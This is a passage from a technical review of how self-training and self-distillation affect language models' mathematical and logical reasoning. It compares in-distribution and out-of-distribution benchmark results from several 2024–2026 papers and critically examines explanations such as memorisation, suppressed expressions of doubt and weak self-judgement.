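| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −4.5 | −25.0 | −4.1 |
| Llama3-8B | −1.7 | −17.9 | −10.7 |

Only two of the four models fit the description on GSM8K. The other two got worse on GSM8K as well as on the OOD tests, which suggests general damage from training more than a shortcut. Both improved on MATH, though Llama3-8B gained only 1.1 points. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some models don't benefit from self-training, particularly those that already perform well.

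The MAWPS figure for the smallest model is doubtful. Elsewhere in the same paper, the model's score rises from 12.8% to 32.9% after self-training. A 9.4-point drop from 12.8% would give 3.4%, which matches a MAWPS score the paper reports for a merged model, so the chart may show the merged model's result instead. The smallest model also made large gains on two other out-of-distribution sets of simple word problems, from 7.3% to 35.8% on SVAMP and from 8.7% to 51.4% on ASDiv.

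The SAT-Math results may be imprecise. Many scores are multiples of 1/32, as they would be on a test with 32 questions. On a test that short, an 18.8-point fall means six fewer correct answers, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. Still, all four models' scores fell by at least 15 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the falls.

### Which layers changed

To explain the losses, Yuan and colleagues compared how much each layer of a model matters for reasoning with how much self-training changed it. A language model processes text through a stack of these layers, each with its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

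For importance, they multiplied each weight w by the gradient of the loss L with respect to that weight, then added up the absolute values across the layer:

importance of a layer = Σ |(∂L/∂w) · w|.

The gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the weight. Multiplying it by the weight gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. To measure how much a layer changed, they calculated the distance between each of its weight matrices before and after training, then added up the distances.

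In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the early and late layers were most important on MATH problems, while the middle layers were most important on BookCorpus, a collection of ordinary prose from books. Self-training on MATH changed the middle layers most, whereas the early and late layers had changed most in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, a specialised model with stronger mathematical ability. Yuan and colleagues infer that self-training mainly changed layers that matter little for reasoning, and conclude from this that the model had memorised its training data.

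This evidence is correlational, and there are several reasons to doubt the inference:

- The differences are small. On the scale Yuan and colleagues used, every layer changed by roughly 3.2 to 3.8 units, so the most altered layer moved about a fifth more than the least altered one.
- The comparison model had trained on 700 billion tokens of real data, and its layers had changed nearly 200 times as much. Its different pattern might reflect the amount of training.
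- Fine-tuning on 7,500 human-written MATH solutions also changed the middle layers most, although it changed the early and late layers more than self-training did. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning generally leaves early and late layers relatively intact.
- A small change to an important layer can affect the output more than a large change to an unimportant one, so the size of a change doesn't show where the model learned most.

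The interpretation is also hard to disprove, because Yuan and colleagues first treat small changes in the important layers as a sign of memorisation, then treat changes they describe as significant in the same way when they explain why their remedy works.

### Merging the trained model with the base model

The remedy is iterative model merging, which averages the weights of the trained model with those of the base model after each round. Let θ be the base model's weights, θ_start the weights at the beginning of the round, and δ the change that fine-tuning made during it. The merged weights are

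θ_merged = αθ + (1 − α)(θ_start + δ̂),

where α is the share given to the base model and δ̂ is a thinned-out version of δ. To make δ̂, the method discards each individual change with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the average change the same. The merged model then writes the solutions for the next round.

Suppose a single weight goes from 1.00 to 1.20 in the first round, with α = 0.5, the value Yuan and colleagues chose. Without thinning, the merged weight is 1.10. With thinning at p = 0.5, the change of 0.20 becomes either 0 or 0.40, so the merged weight is either 1.00 or 1.20, and the average is still 1.10.

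For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the first round gave these results.

| Test | Base model | After self-training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (ID) | 63.0% | 58.5% | 69.3% |
| SAT-Math | 75.0% | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| MAWPS | 90.0% | 85.9% | 89.4% |
| SVAMP | 77.7% | 59.0% | 69.2% |
| ASDiv | 82.8% | 72.5% | 76.4% |
| MathQA | 62.5% | 24.9% | 57.3% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 53.6% | 40.1% | 52.6% |

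Merging recovered much of the performance lost on out-of-distribution tests, though every score on those tests stayed below the base model's. On GSM8K, the merged model beat both models it combined, so merging did more than undo the training. Llama3-8B followed the same pattern, scoring 55.1% on GSM8K before training, 53.4% after training and 61.2% after merging.

Merging can also undo useful changes. It cut the smallest Qwen model's score from 35.8% to 5.9% on SVAMP and from 51.4% to 3.7% on ASDiv, leaving both below the base model's scores.

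These results don't confirm the explanation based on layers. Merging applied the same α to every layer, so in the first round it shrank the changes everywhere without correcting the supposed mismatch. Yuan and colleagues tested the explanation most directly with a version that kept more of the change in important layers, but the results didn't support it. This version did no better than plain merging on the training benchmarks and worse on the OOD ones, scoring 49.3% on SAT-Math compared with 56.2%. This could be because, as they suggest, the importance scores had overfitted to the training benchmark or uneven merging had left the layers inconsistent with one another.

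### Is memorisation the right explanation?

Memorising individual training problems would not by itself help a model solve new GSM8K problems, so the in-distribution gains must come from something that carries over between problems in the benchmark, such as a sound method, a shortcut or a familiar answer style. Several other effects of training could lower the out-of-distribution scores.

Forgetting is an obvious possible explanation for the drop on MAWPS. Yuan and colleagues distinguish their finding from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. In their account, a superficial reasoner loses the ability to generalise but retains most of what it had learned. This distinction is hard to apply here because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 90% of MAWPS problems before self-training, so a later drop means it lost an ability it already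 had. The recovery after averaging with the base model is what we would expect if training had partly overwritten that ability.

Answer format may account for some of the largest losses. MathQA questions have five choices, so random guessing scores about 20%. After the third round of fine-tuning, the same Qwen model scored 12.8%, and merging immediately restored it to 53.4%. Weaker reasoning alone would normally lower a score towards chance, not below it. A model trained to give GSM8K's numerical answers might work out the right value but fail to name an option. Wrong options that match common mistakes could also pull the score below chance, and the published accuracies aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

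Format could have the opposite effect for the smallest Qwen model. Before self-training, it solved more than 30% of GSM8K problems, which take two to eight steps, but only 7.3% of SVAMP's simpler ones. Such a low score on easier arithmetic suggests a problem with how it presented its answers. The jump to 35.8% may then reflect a change in presentation, and the sharp drop after merging may reflect a return to the old one.

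Harder problems can magnify a slight loss of reliability. If training lowers the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 96%, and the steps are independent, accuracy falls from 94% to 88% on three-step problems and from 82% to 66% on ten-step problems. This effect could contribute to Wu and colleagues' results, because MATH algebra is harder than GSM8K. It does not explain well the MAWPS losses of Yuan and colleagues' three larger models, which scored higher on MAWPS than on GSM8K before self-training. Training can also lower OOD scores by suppressing expressions of doubt that help a model catch its own mistakes.

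Two of the models also lost points when Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned them on solutions written by a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, instead of their own. Llama2-7B lost 6.2 points on SAT-Math and 9 on MAWPS, less than it had lost in self-training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost nothing on SAT-Math but 17.2 points on MAWPS, compared with 4.1 in self-training. These results only partly support the claim that models lose more when trained on their own solutions.

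Unlike McCoy and colleagues with HANS, neither group compared the models' wrong answers with those a particular shortcut would produce. The falling scores show that the gains were narrow, but without that comparison they don't show why. Scoring the mathematical result separately from its format would be a simple first step towards finding the cause.

### Later work with more varied problems

Newer experiments suggest that OOD losses depend partly on the training problems. *OpenSIR* (2025) describes a loop in which the model starts from a single example, then invents and solves new problems. Although the training was in mathematics, scores on general reasoning tests rose by 2.7 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 3.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two models with extensive earlier training in reasoning gained more, with increases of 4.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B.

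The comparison methods included reinforcement learning on more than 7,000 human-annotated problems. The best of them gained only 1.4 points in general reasoning on the two instruction-tuned Llama models, and had a negligible or negative effect on the two reasoning models. *OpenSIR* attributes its advantage to the variety of the problems. That is plausible, but the advantage may also come from changing the problems as training proceeds, which doesn't happen with a fixed training set.

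*ReverseMath* (2026) tested a more limited change, adding reversed versions of 1,000 GSM8K problems to the training data. A reversed problem gives the original answer and asks for one of the quantities stated in the original problem. Adding reversed problems beat adding duplicates of the ordinary problems in 17 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were clearest on harder benchmarks less similar to GSM8K and less consistent on GSM8K itself, so the benefit of training on GSM8K material can extend to other benchmarks.

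## Training on solutions written with the answer in view

STaR's rationalisation step trained a model on reasoning it had written with the correct answer as a hint. Self-distillation extends this idea by training one copy of a model, the student, to match the predictions of another copy, the teacher, which has the solution in its prompt. Kim, Luo and colleagues found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) that this can badly damage mathematical reasoning even when the solutions are correct.

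### The training objective

The student first writes a solution y to a problem x. At each position t in that solution, training compares two sets of next-token probabilities. The student's are based on the problem and the text so far, while the teacher's also take account of a context c, such as a worked solution. The loss is

L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad π_θ(· | x, c, y_<t) ).

π_θ is the model with weights θ, and y_<t is the text before position t. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Stopgrad holds the teacher fixed during the update. *DemoPSD* (2026) explains that without it, the teacher could shift towards the student and stop using the solution.

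*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) rewrites the same signal as a credit for each token, equal to the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Suppose the student assigns "Wait" a probability of 20%, and the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, assigns it 2%. The credit is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, so training makes "Wait" less likely at that point. This can happen even in a solution that reaches the correct answer, because the loss contains no score for the final answer.

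### Two sets of 800 correct solutions

Kim and colleagues first tried a simpler version, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model from 2025 that writes out long reasoning before its solution. The model generated two training sets of 800 correct solutions each. It wrote one set unaided, using about 12,000 tokens per solution, and the other with a full solution in the prompt, using about 2,000.

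| Test | Base model | Trained on unaided solutions | Trained on solutions written with the answer in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME25 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC23 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 editions of an American mathematics competition, with 30 problems each. AMC23 comes from an easier competition, and MATH500 is a sample of 500 MATH problems. The small changes after training on unaided solutions could be due to chance, but the losses in the last column are far too large to be explained by chance.

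An answer filter would have accepted every solution in both sets, so lucky guesses can't explain the difference. Length might explain it, since the solutions written with help were one-sixth as long and may have taught the model to stop early. The comparison also has no in-distribution (ID) test, so it can't show whether the damage was worse on unfamiliar problems.

### SDPO against GRPO

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which applies the loss above to the student's own attempts. The teacher's extra context is either a successful attempt at the same problem or feedback such as an error message. SDPO outperformed GRPO in science, tool use and programming while producing shorter outputs.

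Kim and colleagues compared the two methods by training on about 14,000 mathematics problems from DAPO-Math-17k. They tracked the score on the training problems and used AIME24 and AMC23 as out-of-distribution (OOD) tests.

For the DeepSeek model, GRPO raised the AIME24 score from 54.7% to 56.0% and the AMC23 score from 89.3% to 91.1%. SDPO with the full solution cut the AIME24 score by about 40% and the AMC23 score by about 15% in relative terms. SDPO's training score dropped sharply at first, then recovered gradually but stayed below GRPO's. Scores fell on both familiar and unfamiliar problems, which suggests general damage more than a shortcut.

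Training scores were more misleading for Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a thinking stage. With thinking on, Kim and colleagues tried a weaker form of help, giving the teacher the final write-up of the solution but not the thinking behind it. SDPO and GRPO reached similar training scores, but on AIME24, GRPO's score stayed roughly level while SDPO's kept falling as training continued.

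That score comes from problems the model trained on, so the divergence may partly reflect ordinary overfitting. SDPO also didn't lower every OOD score. With thinking off, it raised Qwen3-8B's AMC23 score from 67% to 73%, although GRPO raised it far more. The AIME24 score fell from 25% to 23%, a difference of less than one problem out of 30.

SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, which might have explained the damage. When Kim and colleagues lowered it to GRPO's rate, the decline was slower, but the model ended up reasoning the same way. Letting the teacher change along with the student made the decline worse. Kim and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher.

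### Fewer expressions of doubt

Kim and colleagues blame the loss of "epistemic verbalization", their term for the words a model uses to express doubt as it reasons. They counted ten such words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". To see how help affects the use of these words, they gave the DeepSeek model 100 problems that it usually failed.

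| What the model had in its prompt | Correct | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The problem and a final write-up | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The problem and a solution it had written with help | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The problem and a full solution with its thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter solutions contain fewer of these words, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell, from about 14 with no help to about 5 with the full solution. SDPO passed this style on to the student. GPT-5.4 counted an average of 21 expressions of doubt of any kind per response before training, 24 after GRPO and 9 after SDPO. The student's next-token probabilities also became more concentrated, so the change went beyond wording.

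One AIME24 problem illustrates how this could matter. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two row numbers add up to 999 and the three column numbers add up to 99. The SDPO model correctly worked out that each column's digits must sum to 9 and that the top row's digits must sum to 8. It then counted ten options for each column and answered 1,000, without applying the condition on the top row. The GRPO model checked its work several times, applied both conditions and got the right answer, 45.

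To test the explanation more directly, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during GRPO. They capped the training weight at −0.5 wherever one of the words appeared, so even a correct solution made that word less likely. The DeepSeek model's solutions became shorter and its scores fell, though the damage was milder than with SDPO.

This is evidence that suppressing the words can do harm. It doesn't show how much of SDPO's damage came from suppressing them, because penalising any common words might disrupt reasoning. A matching penalty on neutral words, such as "so" and "then", would have been a useful control.

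As a different control, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher. Without access to solutions, the teacher raised the student's average on three competition tests from 37.2% to 39.2%, so learning from a teacher's token probabilities was not harmful in itself. With solutions in its prompt, the same teacher lowered the average to 35.0%. When the teacher was a copy of the student and had the solutions, the average fell to 30.8%.

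Kaur and colleagues also found fewer signs of doubt after self-distillation, but the differences were small once they adjusted for length. Across five models, the rate per 1,000 tokens fell by 17% for checking words, about 2% for backtracking words and about 4% for hedges. The researchers say their evidence doesn't establish a cause. Stopping too early may matter at least as much as using fewer of these words.

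### How narrow training hides the damage

Kim and colleagues suspected that SDPO did well in chemistry and programming, despite the usefulness of doubt, because the training problems were so similar to one another, or so few. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions but only six main types. The programming set had 131 problems, all used for both training and testing, with some test cases held back.

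They checked this by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems and comparing the results with those from the full set.

| Distinct training problems | SDPO's score on the training problems | SDPO's score on AIME24 and MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 128 | Rose quickly, with solutions up to eight times shorter | Below the base model, with the largest losses from the fewest problems |
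| 512 | Fell behind GRPO's | Below the base model |
| About 14,000 | Rose much more slowly than GRPO's | Still below the base model |

GRPO's out-of-distribution (OOD) scores improved as the number of training problems grew, and its solutions became longer. With SDPO, the runs that performed best on the training problems had the largest drops in OOD performance.

A model can lose the valuable habit of checking its work without much effect on its training score. Suppose its first approach is right with probability p, and checking corrects a fraction d of its mistakes. Its accuracy is then p + (1 − p)d, and without checking it falls by (1 − p)d. As an invented example, let d = 0.4. On a few problems the model has practised many times, p might be 0.95, so checking adds only 2 percentage points. On new problems with p = 0.4, it adds 24.

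The training score may even rise, because a direct solution is more likely to finish within the token limit. Kaur and colleagues saw a similar effect in testing. Models trained by self-distillation matched or beat the original models when limited to 4,000–8,000 tokens, but matched or fell below them at 32,000–38,000. A test with a tight limit could therefore fail to detect the damage even if its problems were new.

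### Retesting SDPO's gains

In October 2026, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated the programming experiment with half of the problems kept out of training (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*). The table gives the change in percentage points after 200 training steps.

| Model | SDPO, training problems with unseen test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
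| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The new problems came from the same benchmark, so this is an in-distribution test, and SDPO's failure on it is ordinary overfitting. GRPO also overfitted. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 21 points on the training problems when they were graded with unseen test cases, but by less than 4 points on new problems.

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared each method's first update with the direction that would most increase the score on new problems. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO's update pointed partly towards that direction (a cosine similarity of +0.12) and SDPO's partly away from it (−0.17). But this measure predicts the final result poorly. SDPO's update for Olmo had a similarity of +0.06, yet that model's score on new problems fell the most.

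Their science and tool-use experiment separates ID from OOD performance more clearly. They trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects at a time (four sciences and tool use), then tested it on unseen questions from all five. Average accuracy in the training subject rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and to 67.0% with GRPO. After training on a science, average accuracy in the other subjects fell by 7.1 to 16.6 points with SDPO but rose by about 1 point with GRPO. After training on tool use, it rose by 0.9 points with SDPO and fell by 2.1 points with GRPO.

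Suppressed doubt is a less obvious explanation here, because these tasks mostly require choosing one of four options or writing a short command. Forgetting or a change in answer format may have contributed to the lower scores. After SDPO training on physics, for example, the average tool-use score fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, with large differences between runs.

### Is this a shortcut?

These losses can occur even when a model doesn't rely on a misleading cue, such as position in the star-and-moon pictures. In self-distillation, the teacher's reasoning can be entirely valid, but the teacher uses the solution to choose its steps. The student learns to reason just as directly, but it doesn't have the solution that made this directness safe.

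Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, connect the problem to the "imitation gap" in robotics, where a student copies decisions based on information it doesn't have. They argue that the teacher can safely use such information if the student can work it out for itself at test time. In their example, a driving system with only a camera learns from a teacher with an exact map of the scene, and it can recover much of the map from the image. A mathematics student, however, can't recover the solution from the problem without doing the search that the teacher skipped.

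The student also lacks the solution when it faces new problems of a familiar type, so if missing information were the only cause, we would expect losses on ID tests too. These losses may not appear, partly because training covers only a few types of problem. The student can learn which method each of these types needs, which makes up for the missing solution, but it lacks this knowledge for other types.

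Applying a remembered method without checking that it fits would work on the training problems and fail elsewhere, which meets the definition of a shortcut. Kim and colleagues found results compatible with this, but they didn't test whether the wrong answers were the ones a remembered method would give. The mistake in the grid problem looks more like a missed check.

### Proposed fixes

Asking the teacher to express doubt doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues told it to reason from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible. With the solution still in its prompt, it went from 9 doubt words per solution to 31, still far fewer than the 183 it used without help. The student did slightly better but still lost much of its accuracy.

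In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, a teacher given only the final answer did less damage than one given the full solution, but it also produced smaller gains at short token limits. Robert and Qader nevertheless rank the final answer as the riskiest kind of help, because the student cannot reconstruct it. They acknowledge that the evidence for their ranking is incomplete, so it is still unclear which kind of help is best.

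Other proposals limit where the teacher's signal applies. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) uses GRPO for correct attempts and SDPO for incorrect ones, so the teacher no longer discourages doubt in correct solutions. *MASS* (2026) hides different parts of the reference solution and keeps only the corrections it classifies as reliable, which may make the student less specialised to its training problems.

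Any such method needs a control to show that the solution itself is helping. On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a close relative of SDPO, had improved competition scores by pairing a student with thinking off and a teacher with thinking on. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated this with Qwen3-8B, whose average score with thinking off was 19.3%. OPSD raised it to 33.1% when the teacher had the right solution, 33.2% when it had the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% when it had none. When the teacher's thinking was also off, all three versions scored between 19% and 21%. The student had gained from imitating a teacher that thought at length, and giving the teacher the solution had not helped.

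## Training on small logic puzzles and testing on larger ones

Logic puzzles allow a more controlled test than a second mathematics benchmark because a program can make them larger while keeping the rules and answer format the same. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained models on small puzzles without an answer key, then tested them on larger ones. Accuracy usually rose on both sizes, but which size improved more depends on how you measure the gain.

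### Knights and Knaves

Everyone in a Knights and Knaves puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The task is to work out who is which from their statements. In one two-person puzzle, Zoey says "Oliver is not a knight", and Oliver says "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave".

1. Suppose Zoey is a knight. Her statement is then true, so Oliver is a knave.
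2. Oliver's statement is true if its two halves (he is a knight, Zoey is a knave) are both true or both false. Here both are false, so the statement is true. But a knave can't make a true statement, so Zoey is not a knight.
3. Zoey must be a knave, which makes her statement false and Oliver a knight. Both halves of his statement are now true, as they should be.

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark. Let B_i be true if person i is a knight, and let S_i be that person's statement. A solution must make B_i ⇔ S_i true for every person, which a program can check exactly. A model's answer counts as correct only if it identifies everyone correctly.

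Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight. Researchers can therefore control the distribution shift precisely by changing the number of people, but adding people also makes the puzzles harder. The solver has more statements to reconcile, and a blind guess is right 25% of the time with two people but only 0.4% with eight.

### A model that judges its own solutions

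Qi and colleagues studied closed-loop self-evolution, in which the loop starts with only a base model and a set of problems without answers. The same model writes the solutions and judges them, with a different prompt for each role. In the standard version, one round has four steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each puzzle.
2. It judges each solution 16 times, calling it correct or incorrect.
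3. A solution is accepted if at least 60% of the judgements are favourable (10 or more out of 16) and rejected if at most 40% are (6 or fewer). Solutions in between drop out.
4. The researchers pair accepted solutions with rejected ones to the same puzzle and train the model on the pairs with DPO.

Repeated judging reduces random inconsistency, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. This loop could therefore reinforce a shortcut that gives wrong answers, as long as the model consistently judges those answers correct.

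Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, judged solutions poorly at first. Qi and colleagues gave it 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to training puzzles, and it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. After one round of training, it accepted 31 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones.

### Results after one round

Qi and colleagues trained Gemma only on puzzles with two or three people, so puzzles of other sizes are out-of-distribution. For comparison, they also trained a copy on pairs sorted by the true answers.

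| Training | 2–3 people (ID) | 4–5 people (OOD) | 6–8 people (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One round on its own judgements | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% |
| One round on true answers | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% |

Self-training improved results on puzzles of every size. The ID–OOD gap between the smallest and largest puzzles widened slightly, from 51.7 to 53.4 points, while the gap between the smallest and the middle group narrowed from 31.0 to 25.5 points. Other ways of comparing the gains lead to different conclusions.

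| Gain from self-training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 8.9 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| Relative increase in accuracy | 14% | 46% | 70% |
| Share of errors removed | 23% | 21% | 8% |
| Increase in log-odds | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The relative increase divides the gain by the starting accuracy, which makes gains look larger on the large puzzles, where accuracy started low, while the share of errors removed divides the gain by the starting error rate, which makes gains look larger on the small ones. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for an accuracy p, treat right and wrong answers symmetrically. The odds of a right answer rose from 1.63 to 2.44 on the small puzzles, a factor of about 1.5, and from 0.115 to 0.212 on the largest, a factor of about 1.85.

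A model can show a large relative increase on big puzzles without learning anything special about them. Suppose a puzzle takes one independent step per person. The rise from 62.0% to 70.9% on puzzles averaging 2.5 people would then mean that each step became about 5.5% more likely to succeed. Over seven steps, that compounds to an increase of about 46%. The observed increase of 70% is larger, but the test had only a few hundred large puzzles, so the difference could easily be chance.

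None of these measures is right for every purpose, but they all show that the model improved on puzzles larger than any it had trained on. A shortcut that worked only on puzzles with two or three people would not have produced that improvement.

### The oracle gap

The "generalization gap" in the paper's title is not the ID–OOD gap. It is the oracle gap, the accuracy a model loses by training on its own judgements instead of true answers:

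oracle gap = accuracy after training on true answers − accuracy after training on its own judgements.

The oracle gap is the difference in accuracy between a model trained on true answers and a self-trained model on the same test. After one round, it was 7.5 points on the small puzzles and 3.9 on the largest. The ID–OOD gap is the difference between one model's accuracy on the small puzzles and its accuracy on the largest. It was larger after training on true answers (57.0 points) than after self-training (53.4), even though the model trained on true answers was more accurate at every size.

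Averaged over all sizes, the oracle gap after one round was 5.9 points (46.6% against 40.7%). Qi and colleagues report a larger gap of 8–13 points for the 4B model because they compare each version of the loop with a model trained on true answers in two stages, including on puzzles with four or five people. That comparison combines the benefit of true answers with that of more training on harder puzzles.

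### More rounds, harder puzzles and revision

Qi and colleagues then tried three ways to make better use of the model's own judgements. One, the iterative version, repeats the loop on the same small puzzles. Another, the curriculum version, runs a round on puzzles with two or three people and then a round on puzzles with four or five, so only the puzzles with six to eight people remain out-of-distribution.

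In the revision version, the model criticises a solution and then rewrites it, up to four times. When it judges one attempt incorrect and the next correct, the two become a training pair.

| Training of Gemma 3 4B | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, own judgements | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Revision, own judgements | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
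| Three rounds, own judgements | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Curriculum, own judgements | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| Curriculum, true answers | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Further rounds did little to improve the score on the largest puzzles, which was 20.3% after the second round and 19.7% after the third. The third round's overall gain, to 44.1%, depended on lowering the acceptance threshold to 50% for that round. With the threshold at 60% throughout, the overall score fell from 43.3% to 42.5%.

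Qi and colleagues also followed one self-judged round with a round on true answers, again using only puzzles with two or three people. Accuracy on puzzles with 6–8 people reached 30.2%, compared with 20.3% when the second round was also self-judged. Noise in the model's judgements therefore seems to have limited transfer at least as much as the size of the training puzzles did.

Revision worked best on the larger Gemma 3 12B. It raised overall accuracy from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% reached by one round of training on true answers. On the largest puzzles, revision scored 27.5% and training on true answers scored 27.0%. However, the gains from revision did not transfer strongly to larger puzzles. Accuracy rose 7.1 points on small puzzles but only 3.1 on the largest, or 0.47 against 0.16 in log-odds. The 4B model showed the opposite pattern, gaining more in log-odds on large puzzles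 than on small ones.

Revision can also make a correct solution wrong. In 100 attempts by the 4B model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong solutions and broke 12 right ones. For Gemma 3 1B, revision broke about as many solutions as it corrected, leaving overall accuracy at 7.8%. Blind guessing would score about 7% on the same mix of sizes, so this model had little puzzle-solving ability for revision to build on.

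Qi and colleagues suggest that self-judgement becomes more effective as models grow. However, *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that, among frontier models, the stronger generator had a larger gap between the solutions it could produce and those it could identify as correct. That work concerns mathematics problems with diverse answers, so it doesn't directly contradict the puzzle result, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from three sizes of Gemma.

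### One attempt and 32 attempts

Qi and colleagues also measured how often the 4B model solved a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts.

| Rounds of self-training | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 78.0% |
| 1 | 40.7% | 77.4% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 78.8% |

The model became much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first try, but it solved hardly any more puzzles when given 32 tries (pass@32). As with Wu and colleagues' word problems, self-training seems mainly to have made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting both single-try and multiple-try scores because they can move in opposite directions. Here pass@32 barely changed, so there is no sign that the model lost solutions overall, though losses on some puzzles could have offset gains on others.

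Pass@32 is a crude measure on these puzzles because random guessing scores so well. Random guesses at the identities would include the right answer within 32 tries almost every time with two people and about 12% of the time with eight, for an average of about 60% over the seven sizes. Much of the 78% could therefore reflect luck, and the average could hide a change on the largest puzzles.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose in *Beyond Pass@k* to count the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On probability problems from an unfamiliar distribution, a Qwen model without RLVR training beat versions trained with RLVR when it had a very large number of attempts. Its advantage largely disappeared when a problem counted as solved only if at least 2.5% of the attempts were right. Applying such a threshold to each puzzle size would show whether self-training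 had turned rare successes on large puzzles into reliable ones.

### Training on open-ended problems

To see whether the method works beyond puzzles, Qi and colleagues trained models on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and science questions. Many of these problems have no answer that a program can check, so the team did not train a version on true answers. The models judged their own solutions as before.

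| Test | Gemma 3 4B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2% → 89.0% | 90.2% → 90.6% |
| MATH500 | 75.8% → 77.4% | 73.5% → 76.0% |
| Hardest MATH problems | 53.7% → 55.1% | 49.7% → 51.5% |
| TabMWP (word problems with tables) | 84.5% → 87.4% | 91.9% → 92.3% |
| Knights and Knaves | 31.0% → 33.2% | 18.1% → 17.6% |

Most of the changes are small improvements, and none are losses as large as those Yuan and colleagues reported on other benchmarks. Doubling the data to 40,000 samples gave Gemma little further benefit and slightly lowered its scores on TabMWP and the puzzles. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model struggles to tell plausible but flawed solutions from correct ones when problems are open-ended. They acknowledge that the difference between the training problems and the tests might also explain the modest gains.

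### Could a shortcut still be at work?

The puzzle experiments show limited transfer to larger puzzles, but not the drop in accuracy that a harmful shortcut would cause. The 4B model's accuracy on the largest puzzles nearly doubled over three rounds of self-training. Rashtchian and colleagues' claim, in slides for the paper, that self-training did not improve OOD generalisation is therefore too strong for this model.

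The result for the 12B model is less clear. After one round without revision, its score rose on small puzzles at all four acceptance thresholds that Qi and colleagues tried, but on the largest puzzles at only one. At the strictest threshold, accuracy went from 77.7% to 80.5% on small puzzles and from 24.4% to 21.2% on the largest. A shortcut would cause changes in these directions, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

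Transfer to larger puzzles can be much stronger. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with true answers to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles with three to seven people. Its accuracy on puzzles with eight people rose from 1% to 67%. Going from seven people to eight is a much smaller shift than going from three to eight, and the training method also differed, so the result doesn't show how much the true answers contributed.

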